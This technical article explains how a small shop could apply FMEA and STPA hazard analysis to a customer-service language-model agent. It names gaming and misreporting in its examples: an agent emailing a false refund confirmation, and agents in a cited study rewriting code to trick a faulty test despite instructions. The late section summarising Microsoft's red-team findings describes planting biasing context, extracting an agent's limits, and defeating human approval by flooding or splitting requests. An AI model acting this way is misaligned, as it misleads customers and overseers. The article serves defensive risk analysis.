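# Hazard analysis for small deployments of language-model agents: FMEA, STPA and detectability ratings

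## Small agent deployments and the two methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are methods for working out in advance how a system might cause an accident. Engineers use them on vehicles, aircraft and other systems that can kill people. An FMEA starts from the parts of a system and lists the ways each can fail. An STPA starts from unwanted outcomes and looks for commands that could cause them, including commands from parts that are working correctly. Few people use either method outside safety-critical fields. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) makes this observation about software built on machine learning.

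A language-model agent is software that lets a language model choose which tools to use and respond to what they return. It can send messages, move money or change files, and a firm of a few people can run one using a model rented from a vendor. How useful FMEA and STPA could be to such a firm depends on how the agent works and which parts of it the firm can change.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. In each round, the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions and any documents it has fetched. The model then generates text. If that text has the form of a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts another round. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program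 stops it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, label the stages of a round with letters. A round starts from a state *S*, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model generates a text *Y* from this state, and the program extracts an action *A* from the text. The tool then returns a result *O*, which becomes part of the state for the next round.

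The model only writes text. Ordinary code turns that text into an action, such as a call to a payment service, so someone can place a check between *Y* and *A*. The loop also carries mistakes forward. A wrong order number in the second round becomes part of the context for the third, and later rounds build on it.

### A shop with one agent

Take a shop of six people with one customer-service agent. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on a vendor's servers and the shop pays for access. The agent handles 200 conversations a day. It can look up orders, refund up to $500 and send email. The shop can reverse a refund for 24 hours, and each morning the owner reads some of the transcripts. Four problems could turn up on an ordinary day:

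- The wrong-order refund: a customer with two recent orders complains about one, and the agent refunds the other.
- The invented policy: a customer asks about sending back a worn jacket, and the agent replies with a returns rule the shop has never had.
- The false confirmation: the refund call fails, and the agent emails the customer that the money is on its way.
- The double refund: the refund call times out, so the agent issues the refund again, although the first call had gone through.

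Some evidence supports focusing on refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service and checked the transcripts against rules on unauthorised changes, transaction amounts, identity checks and attempts to get round policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules least often, and severe violations were rare. The test had only 26 tasks and a language model judged the results, so it is better evidence of which mistakes are most common than of how often the shop should expect them.

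At this volume, a mistake that occurs once in a thousand conversations happens about every five days. The 24-hour limit can also leave little time to catch it. If a refund goes out just after the owner finishes the morning's reading, the next reading is almost a full day away, and the owner may not open that transcript at all.

The shop is a small deployer, meaning a person or organisation with no safety staff that runs an agent on a model it did not train and cannot inspect. The owner still writes the prompt (the standing instructions), picks the tools and sets permissions such as the $500 limit. The shop also decides what data goes into the context, for instance whether to include the real returns policy, and which checks run before or after money moves. It is easy to leave most of these controls unused. Hong and colleagues examined an assistant that recommends hiking trails inside ChatGPT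 and knew of no safeguards on it beyond its prompt and those built in by the vendor, an arrangement they regard as common.

The vendor controls the rest, including updates and the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what the model generates. The shop cannot see or change the weights. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may release new versions under the same model name without notice, so outputs change even though the customer has changed nothing. Some vendors offer a seed, a number that fixes the random draws in text generation, but Hydari and Iqbal note that vendors may promise only best-effort repeatability because the underlying systems can change. The shop's analysis may therefore be out of date within a few months.

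### Failing parts and unsafe interactions

FMEA grew out of US military reliability practice. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but notes that published accounts disagree about the year and the organisation. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst takes each item in a design, proposes ways it could fail, traces the effects on the item, the next level up and the whole system, and classes each failure by severity. The method assumes that systems fail because parts fail, as when a valve sticks or a relay wears out, and that engineers can measure how often this happens. The standard states that it "does not apply to software".

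STPA is based on a different model of accidents, called STAMP, which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In this model, human or automatic controllers issue commands and receive feedback, and losses occur when their control does not keep the system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off those sensors. Engineers knew about that effect, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the engines cut out 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed. To apply the model to a design, the analyst names the losses, maps who controls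 what, searches for unsafe commands and works out how each could come about.

STPA's advantage over older methods is less settled than its handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas report there that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. But eight years later, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, an older method from the process industry, and that the published ones often have weak designs.

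The double refund resembles the lander case in that each part works as intended but the combination causes harm. The payment service pays when it receives a valid request, and the timeout stops the program from waiting forever. Retrying after an error is normally good behaviour, and Rabanser and colleagues name retries as one way a robust agent copes with faulty tools. Together, these behaviours can refund the customer twice. An FMEA can still catch this if whoever fills in the worksheet thinks of "times out after succeeding" as a way for the refund call to fail, but a list of parts does little to prompt that entry. FMEA suits the wrong-order refund much better, because one identifiable step, choosing the order, has gone wrong.

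Both methods require strict use of three terms. A loss is an outcome the people affected do not accept, such as money paid wrongly or data destroyed. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad but possible conditions. Once the agent has refunded the wrong order, the shop is in a hazardous state, and the loss occurs if nobody notices before the 24-hour window closes. A failure mode is one specific way in which a part or step fails, such as "the refund call carries the wrong order number". A hazard can arise without a failure mode, as in the lander example, and many failure modes, such as a clumsy greeting, never lead to a hazard.

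### Three properties that strain both methods

Both methods require someone who can say what each part does. This is hard for a language model because the same input can give different outputs, small changes in wording alter its behaviour, and no written specification of that behaviour exists.

The variation between runs begins with how a model generates text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

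$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *T*, the temperature, is a setting that sharpens or flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next moves, treating each as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
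|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the same message leads to an order lookup about 64% of the time and to a flat refusal about 2% of the time. Each choice changes what the tools return and therefore the model's next input, so two runs that differ in one token can end with different amounts of money in the customer's account.

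Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, since the program then takes the top-scoring token every time. A hosted agent's output may still vary. The vendor's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the shop can't control whose requests share its batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a request's batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because of rounding, the sums then differ in their last digits, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

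Rabanser and colleagues measured how much this matters for whole tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model offered the setting, and scored how consistently the agent succeeded or failed. A task scores 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time; four successes out of five score 0.36. Consistency was modest for all 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. So an owner who tries a tricky refund once and sees the right result has learned rather little about whether the agent would get it right again.

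Sensitivity to wording would remain a problem even if every run were repeatable. The same researchers rewrote each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, and compared success rates with those on the original text. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Most models coped well with the broken tools and changed formats, but they varied widely in their sensitivity to rephrasing, which the researchers call counterintuitive. This matters to the shop because customers will phrase one request in many ways ("cancel my subscription", "end my plan"), and any edit to the prompt, even one meant to fix a fault, may change behaviour in cases the owner did not check.

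The missing specification harms FMEA most. The Department of Defense expects the analyst to define failure for each output by "performance parameters and allowable limits". A pump's data sheet gives such limits, but nothing comparable describes what the model will do with a given message. The shop can only write down requirements, for example that the agent refund only the order the customer named. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, connect this lack of specifications in machine learning with errors that appear only when tools act in combination. Their example is a calendar agent with just three tools, which list events, change events and send email. It moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the purpose of the appointment in its email to colleagues. They recommend agents with one narrow task, for which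 an owner can at least state the requirements precisely. The shop's agent roughly meets that description.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. The method relies on parts having known functions and breaking down randomly at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur until somebody changes it. The distinction is less clear for agents than for ordinary code. An agent may refund the wrong order on one run and not on the next with identical input, so the error has a frequency, as a sticking valve does. But that frequency applies to one prompt, one mix of customers and one version of the model, and it can change when any of these changes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an FMEA to certify an agent as reliable. It matters less to a six-person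 shop that wants a list of things to guard against, and Khlaaf does leave room for FMEA as a component-level tool within a broader assessment.

STPA avoids part of this problem because it needs no failure rates and does not assume that the specified functions are safe. Its own difficulty is that the shop can inspect only part of how an agent makes decisions. In Leveson's account, a controller acts on a process model, which represents the thing it controls, and accidents can happen when that model is wrong. In conventional software, an engineer can inspect both the variables that store the process model and the algorithm that turns it into commands. An agent's process model is largely the text in its context, which the shop can read, but the shop cannot inspect how the language model's weights turn that text into a refund. Given the same text, the language model may issue the refund one day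 and decline it the next.

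## Failure mode and effects analysis of an agent

An FMEA is a table with one row for each way something can go wrong. The columns hold the failure mode, its effects and causes, the controls already in place, three ratings and an action. In the car industry, each action also has a due date and a named person responsible for it (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). Once that person has finished the action, the team rates the row again.

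### Filling in the worksheet

The shop's owner first has to decide whether each row covers a component, such as the language model or the payment service, or a step of the task, such as finding the order or issuing the refund. This choice changes the entries, as Fakhravar (2020) shows with a camera in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*. In a list of components, "camera module is damaged" is a failure mode, and its effect is that the camera does not run. In a list of functions, the failure mode is that the camera does not run.

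An FMEA of an agent works better when it lists steps rather than components, because the owner can state a requirement for each step. In a list of components, the language model would be a single entry, almost every problem would be listed under it as "generates the wrong text", and the shop cannot look inside the model for smaller parts. A refund conversation has about five steps: read the request, find the order, check the returns policy, call the payment service and tell the customer. The owner expects this order, but the agent chooses its own tool calls and may refund before checking the policy, so "skips this step" belongs among the failure modes of every step.

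Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, report on an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. Their team listed "a planner produces an undeliverable plan" as a single failure mode, although many different errors could cause it, and they describe the FMEA as a balance between time and detail.

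In the failure mode column, the owner writes only how the step fails to meet its requirement. "The agent mixed up the orders" is a guess at the cause and "we lose $200" is an effect, so they belong in other columns.

Next come the ratings. Severity scores the effect. On the scales that Barsalou describes, a 10 means danger to a person's life and a 1 means an effect that hardly anyone notices. On such a scale nearly everything the shop worries about would score 2 or 3, so the owner needs a scale based on what the shop can bear, for instance:

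| Severity | Effect on the shop or its customers |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A brief annoyance, or nothing anyone notices |
| 3–4 | One customer gets wrong information or waits for money, and staff spend time putting it right |
| 5–6 | The shop loses up to $500 |
| 7–8 | The shop loses thousands of dollars, or many customers get wrong information |
| 9–10 | The loss threatens the business, or nobody can undo the harm, as when customers' addresses leak |

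Occurrence also runs from 1 to 10, with 10 for a failure that happens all the time. Detectability runs from 1, for a failure that somebody is sure to catch, to 10, for one that nobody would catch. The worksheet entries below cover three of the shop's problems. The ratings are guesses of the kind an owner might make in an afternoon.

| Entry | Wrong-order refund | Invented policy | False confirmation |
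|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Find the order | Answer a question about returns | Tell the customer the outcome |
| Requirement | Refund only the order the customer means | State only rules in the shop's policy | Confirm a refund only after the payment service accepts it |
| Failure mode | Refund call carries the wrong order number | Reply contains a rule the shop does not have | Email confirms a refund that failed |
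| Effect | Shop pays out up to $500 wrongly | Customer sends back a worn jacket and expects a refund | Customer waits for money, then complains |
| Severity | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cause | Context holds two recent orders and the customer gives no number | Context does not include the returns policy | Agent writes the email without taking account of the error |
| Present controls | $500 limit; owner reads some transcripts; 24-hour reversal | Owner reads some transcripts | Owner reads some transcripts |
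| Occurrence | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Detectability | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| RPN | 175 | 192 | 108 |
| Action | Code blocks the refund until the customer confirms the order number | Owner adds the policy to the context | Payment program sends the confirmation itself, after success only |
| New ratings (S, O, D) | 5, 2, 7 | 4, 3, 8 | 4, 2, 9 |
| New RPN | 70 | 96 | 72 |

The RPN, or risk priority number, is the product of the three ratings.

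Analysts disagree on whether the initial ratings should account for existing controls. Barsalou has the team list the controls first and rate with them in mind. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, leave existing controls out of the first round so that they do not bias the analyst. Leaving them out shows the shop what the $500 limit prevents, which is useful to know when someone proposes raising it.

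The actions in the table lower occurrence but not severity. This is typical, because a better check doesn't reduce the effect of a failure that gets past it. Barsalou notes that lowering severity usually requires a change of concept, and gives the example of a university that feared high renovation costs in new housing and switched to interior rooms with layouts that were easy to change, which lowered severity from 7 to 3. The shop could similarly cut the refund limit from $500 to $50, which would make each of the agent's mistakes cost less without changing how many it makes.

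The new ratings are only predictions until somebody has tested the actions. The *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (VDA QMC, 2023), a summary from the German car industry's quality centre, includes confirming that an action works as part of the method. For the invented policy, the owner could ask the agent twenty awkward questions about returns after adding the real policy, and read all the answers.

These numbers depend on judgment, as the entry for the invented policy shows. Its severity is 4 if the owner pictures one customer with one jacket. But the cause is a missing document, so the agent may give a wrong rule to everybody who asks until someone notices. That deserves a severity of 7, which raises the RPN from 192 to 336 without any new information about the agent.

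### The double refund has no natural row

If the owner goes through the same steps looking for the double refund, asking "how could this fail?" at each one won't reveal it, because every part behaves acceptably. That includes the network, which loses a reply now and then.

The entry closest to a double refund is "the refund call times out". Its obvious effect is that the customer waits, which rates a 3 for severity. Under "present controls", the owner would naturally write "the agent tries again". The retry is what pays the customer twice, but the worksheet would then list it as a safeguard, making the row look less urgent.

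Barsalou observes that FMEA does not consider failure modes that result from a combination of events. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, review research on the method and find that it often misses risks at the interfaces between components and unexpected interactions among them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar case from AI in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component appears to have failed.

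A carefully worded requirement can keep the analysis from missing the row for double payment. If the requirement for the payment step reads "pay the agreed amount exactly once", then "pays it twice" clearly violates it. People who have built payment systems know to write "exactly once", but an owner who has not may well leave it out.

### What the risk priority number measures

The traditional way to rank the rows is by their RPN:

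$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The risk priority number is *S* × *O* × *D*, the product of the severity, occurrence and detectability ratings. Each rating runs from 1 to 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. The shop's table might include a row for the agent emailing a customer a list of other customers' addresses, which the owner rates 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. Another row might cover the agent answering so vaguely that the customer has to write again, rated 3, 4 and 4. The leak scores 36 and the vague answer scores 48, so an owner who works from the highest score down would deal with the vague answers first.

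The ratings only put things in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) concludes that multiplying such ratings is mathematically invalid. Suppose the owner had numbered the ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. These labels are as legitimate as the old ones because they keep the levels in the same order. Severity 9 becomes 256 and severity 3 becomes 4, so the leak now scores 1,024 and the vague answer scores 64. This reverses their ranking, although the owner's judgement of both failures is unchanged.

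Attaching real frequencies to the ratings does not help much. Mercolli and colleagues use a scale on which occurrence runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and detectability from less than one chance in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to more than one in five. From the bottom to the top of the detectability scale, the probability of missing a failure grows at least 2,000-fold, while the rating, and so the RPN, grows only tenfold.

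Shebl and colleagues also summarise four objections by the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, so the gaps between scores are uneven. For example, the next score below 1,000 is 900. Very different failures can share a score, and 24 combinations of ratings give 120. The same small change in a rating can also change the RPN by different amounts. Ratings of 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both give 192, but raising severity, the first rating, by one point gives 256 in the first case and 216 in the second. Bowles also argues that nobody can compare RPNs properly without knowing what a point on one scale is worth on the others, which requires information about costs.

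A shop can estimate those costs more easily than a hospital can. Say the agent refunds the wrong order twice a month, three in four of these errors go unnoticed, and the average amount is $80. The expected loss is 2 × 0.75 × $80, or $120 a month. All three figures may be wrong, but they are quantities that can meaningfully be multiplied, and the owner can compare the result with the price of a fix. The calculation fails for the leaked addresses, which have no obvious price. It can also mislead when most failures are trivial and a few are ruinous, because an average is a poor guide to the ruinous ones. Pan and colleagues consider this pattern common for agents. The owner has to consider rows of either kind separately.

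The RPN is still used. *J1739*, a standard from the engineering body SAE International (2021), introduced an alternative, but Barsalou notes that users of the standard may still choose the RPN. In hospitals, *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examines further only the failure modes that score 100 or more, which it calls a practical threshold. Barsalou advises against thresholds. A cut-off of 100 would keep the shop's false confirmation, which scores 108, but would drop it if the owner had rated its detectability 8 instead of 9.

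### Action Priority

The alternative comes from the car industry. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the VDA, its German counterpart, published a joint FMEA handbook that revised the rating scales and replaced the RPN with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The analyst still gives the three ratings but looks up their combination in a table to get a priority of "High", "Medium" or "Low". A High row requires an action or a written reason why the present controls are enough. A Medium row should have one or the other, and a Low row needs neither.

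Barsalou condenses several pages of tables into a single grid. This is the part of the grid that matters most to the shop. Each cell gives two priorities, the first for a failure that is fairly easy to detect (rated 2 to 4) and the second for one that is hard to detect (rated 7 to 10).

| Severity | Occurrence 2–3 | Occurrence 4–5 | Occurrence 6–7 | Occurrence 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Low / Low | Low / Low | Low / Low | Low / Medium |
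| 4–6 | Low / Low | Low / Medium | Medium / Medium | Medium / High |
| 7–8 | Low / Medium | Medium / High | High / High | High / High |
| 9–10 | Low / High | High / High | High / High | High / High |

Priority depends most on severity, then on occurrence, then on detectability. Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. One is rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. It could kill somebody, and its priority is High. The other is rated 2, 6 and 10. It is an annoyance that nobody would catch, and its priority is Low. This is an improvement on the RPN, and it can also reduce the work. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, while 3,199 had a High priority. Acting on the Medium rows as well eliminated the reduction. Ratings in real worksheets are not random, so the reduction would differ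 in practice.

The Action Priority tables do not solve the problem that the leaked addresses exposed in the RPN. They rate both the leaked addresses (9, 2, 2) and the vague answers (3, 4, 4) Low. A real example appears in Gilmore and Rowbottom's worksheet, where treating the wrong patient was rated 10, 2 and 2, and its RPN of 40 kept it out of the ten highest. The highest RPN, 400, was for coaching patients to control their breathing when they did not need it, rated 5, 8 and 10. Under Action Priority, the needless coaching would be High and the wrong patient Low.

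One defence of this result is that the tables, as Barsalou stresses, rank the need for further action rather than risk. The hospital already checked each patient's identity and took images before treatment, so perhaps nothing more was needed. The same could apply to a severe failure at the shop that a reliable check already blocks. But someone may read "Low" as "unimportant" and later remove the check to save time.

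According to Quality Digest (2020), older practice required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Gilmore and Rowbottom tried something similar by writing the three ratings side by side as one number, with severity first, and sorting by it. The wrong-patient failure then moved into the top four. A small deployer can do this in any spreadsheet by sorting on severity before the other two ratings.

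Action Priority only partly suits an agent. The boundaries between High, Medium and Low reflect the car industry's judgement about cars, and a shop that writes its own severity scale has no particular reason to think they suit it. The bottom left cell of the grid is more worrying, because the priority for a rare but very severe failure jumps from Low to High on the detectability rating alone. An owner can easily get that rating wrong when the agent itself reports that all went well. An occurrence rating of 1 also makes every row Low, even at severity 10. A design feature in a car may rule out a failure permanently, but a failure that an agent has never produced may still appear after the vendor's next update. The owner should therefore give an occurrence rating of 1 only where ordinary code makes the failure impossible, as the $500 limit does for a refund of $5,000.

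The wrong-order refund and the invented policy are Medium by these tables, and the false confirmation is Low. If the owner rates the invented policy 7 for severity, it becomes High. Because the ratings are guesses, finer levels are probably not justified for a list of a dozen rows.

### FMEAs written for AI systems

Several groups have adapted FMEA to AI, but none of the versions described here is based on an FMEA of a working language-model agent. Mercolli and colleagues come closest to a complete worksheet. They analyse a generic hospital process in which software marks organs or tumours on a scan and a doctor interprets the result, and they warn readers not to reuse their ratings. A hardware failure gets an RPN of 5. A model that reacts badly to small input changes gets 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, for an RPN of 240, by far the highest in the worksheet.

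Mercolli and colleagues' reasoning suits a small deployer. They knew nothing about the model's robustness, so they assumed it was poor, gave it the worst detectability rating, and looked for a later step that could catch the error. A wrong result harms the patient only if the doctor also misses it, so a careful review by the doctor lets the analyst improve the rating in the next round. The shop can treat its hosted model the same way, as a step that takes in text and sometimes produces wrong text. But the doctor sees each result before it affects a patient, whereas the shop's agent moves money by itself and the owner reads only a sample the next morning. The shop would have to build a similar check before it could improve its rating. Mercolli and colleagues also insist on in-house AI expertise, which a six-person shop is unlikely to have.

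Pan and colleagues propose AI-FMEA, which sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents with their governance. A table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no ratings. The paper's case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of how perception errors spread, so they don't test the method on language-model agents.

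It is still quite useful as a source of rows. The wrong-order refund fits under "unsafe actions", where the causes include a mistaken target and the controls include confirmation, rollback and a check that the agent cannot bypass. The invented policy fits under unsupported generation, with missing citations as a warning sign. Two entries come close to covering the double refund. Pan and colleagues list timeouts as a cause of tool failure and "runaway retries" as a failure of the loop, but a single sensible retry after a call that had succeeded unnoticed is neither. An owner who reads the two entries together might still identify the double refund as a possible failure.

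Microsoft published a list of agent failure modes in April 2025. The list drew on interviews with outside developers and on the work of Microsoft's red team, which had attacked the company's own agents to find weaknesses. It separates security failures, such as an attacker changing the agent's goal, from safety failures that harm users or society. It also marks which failures are new with agents and which, like made-up answers, already existed in other AI systems.

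Microsoft's June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, draws on another year of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories, all of them security failures. Some do not concern the shop, such as one agent lying to another about its permissions. Others can be added directly as rows in the FMEA table. In session context contamination, someone plants information early in a conversation that biases what the agent does later. For example, a customer might mention in the first message that a colleague has already approved the refund. In capability disclosure, the agent reveals how it works, often just because the attacker asked. A customer could learn that the agent refunds up to $500 without review and keep refund requests within that limit.

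The most consistent finding from those attacks was that the red team could get past human approval very often, for example by sending so many requests that people stopped reading them, or by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking parts. An owner who writes "I approve each refund" under present controls should consider this before giving a low detectability rating.

For each category, Microsoft recommends asking whether the failure can happen in one's own system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. Filling in an FMEA row means answering the same questions. The list has stronger evidence behind it than the other adaptations do, because the evidence comes from real agents. But that evidence shows what a skilled attacker can achieve, and none of the shop's four problems needs an attacker, so a worksheet made only from the seven new categories would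 miss all four.

### Do two teams write the same worksheet?

The best evidence on whether the method gives repeatable results comes from hospitals. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same English trust. Each carried out an FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets the results side by side:

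| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams did not agree on the five most important failure modes. This was one comparison on one process, and the hospitals may really have differed in places, but a fourfold difference is hard to believe.

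Shebl and colleagues then compared the worksheets with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The teams also expected failures to be more frequent and more severe than the reports suggested, but this is weaker evidence against them because staff do not report everything that goes wrong. It is harder to excuse two teams of professionals for not listing missed doses, since leaving out a dose is about the simplest way for a drug treatment to fail.

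*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with a quicker "what if" method at a clinic for patients on blood thinners. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same process map with the same facilitators. The FMEA group found 72 risks and the other group found 61. Only 16 of the 72 fully matched a risk on the other list, and none of those 16 was among the 12 that the FMEA group rated most serious. Because the groups differed in both people and method, the study cannot show which caused the gap. Both groups also largely missed problems in communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key weakness. The process map covered only the clinic's own work, and a shop's map might likewise stop at the payment service.

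People agree more when they rate an existing list of failure modes, though the findings are mixed. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups with different amounts of training scored the same failure modes, and only 5% of the RPNs differed significantly. Group scores can be similar even when individual members disagree. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two institutions rated one list of 87 failure modes, and each rater's highest RPN ranged from 90 to 420. None of the most lenient rater's scores would have reached an action threshold of 100.

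Gilmore and Rowbottom's study comes closest to an analysis by one person. A single physicist drafted 34 failure modes, and colleagues then scored them and suggested more. The colleagues' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34. The team removed two entries and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from the draft. That result may be too encouraging for an owner working alone, because the colleagues had the draft in front of them and may have stopped looking once it seemed complete. The worksheet did not cover 13 of the 38 incidents reported over two years. Most of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times.

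The shop's worksheet, if one person fills it in, is therefore a partial list with personal ratings. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method for AI projects but notes that the analysts' expertise limits the quality of the result. An owner who understands refunds well but language models poorly will tend to fill in the rows about refunds. The ratings can still help that owner decide what to do first, but they cannot show a bank or an insurer that the agent is safe. The total RPN may fall only because the owner feels more optimistic.

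A second person helps most by writing a separate list before seeing the first. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both people missed. Potts and colleagues used a method from wildlife counting to estimate that their clinic had about 190 risks in all, far more than either group found. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of shared entries. If the owner lists 12 failure modes, a colleague lists 10 and four appear on both, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. Together they have listed 18, so about 12 are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of, and two people in the same shop will tend to think of the same obvious ones.

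## Occurrence ratings when behaviour varies

An occurrence rating only makes sense if a failure has a rate. Engineers can measure a relay's failure rate by running many copies until they wear out, and the result applies to the next relay because that relay is nearly identical and does the same job. An agent's failure rate changes with the prompt, the customers and the model version, so a measured rate does not carry over in the same way.

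### How far the rate moves

Some of the variation appears even when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same 500 software bugs. The share of bugs solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst run, and a temperature of zero did not reduce the spread. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. If the shop edits a prompt and the change seems to cut errors by three percentage points in a single test, chance may account for all of it, and a test with far fewer than 500 tasks is even noisier.

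Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose much the same kinds of action from run to run but vary more in the order they take them. The order matters for a refund, because an agent that checks the returns policy after paying has failed even if it has taken every step.

Whether an agent looks something up can depend on how the request is worded. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, put the same questions to six open models, whose weights anyone can download, using five wordings for each question. One question asked how many heavy atoms a molecule contains, and the models had a tool that gives the right answer. A small model called Qwen3-8B used the tool under four wordings and was correct each time. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the wrong answer. When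 the researchers put the tool's result directly into the prompt, the model was correct under all five wordings. These models are probably weaker than the one a shop would rent, but the remedy is simple. The shop's program can fetch the customer's orders and the returns policy in every conversation, so the agent no longer has to decide to look them up.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a larger variation among agents that were free to choose what to do in simulated public services. In an education scenario, one model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording with the same meaning, and 100% under another. With only ten runs per rewording, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. For small models that come close to passing a test, *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) advises deployers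 to check reliability across several phrasings, because a result from a single prompt is fragile.

The rest of the context also affects how often a failure occurs, and even sentences that look harmless can matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test. With no other information, 4 of 68 agents did so anyway. When the instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. A shop owner might add a similar sentence, such as "refunds under $500 go through automatically", without thinking about its effect on the agent.

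The shop has the least control over the model version. Even with the same weights, the vendor's serving software affects results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a comparison in which changing only that software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. New models do not reliably fix the problem. Across 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly, with more progress in customer service than in open-ended research tasks.

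### What a clean test shows

The owner can still measure a rate for the agent as it stands today. Suppose the agent fails in each conversation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

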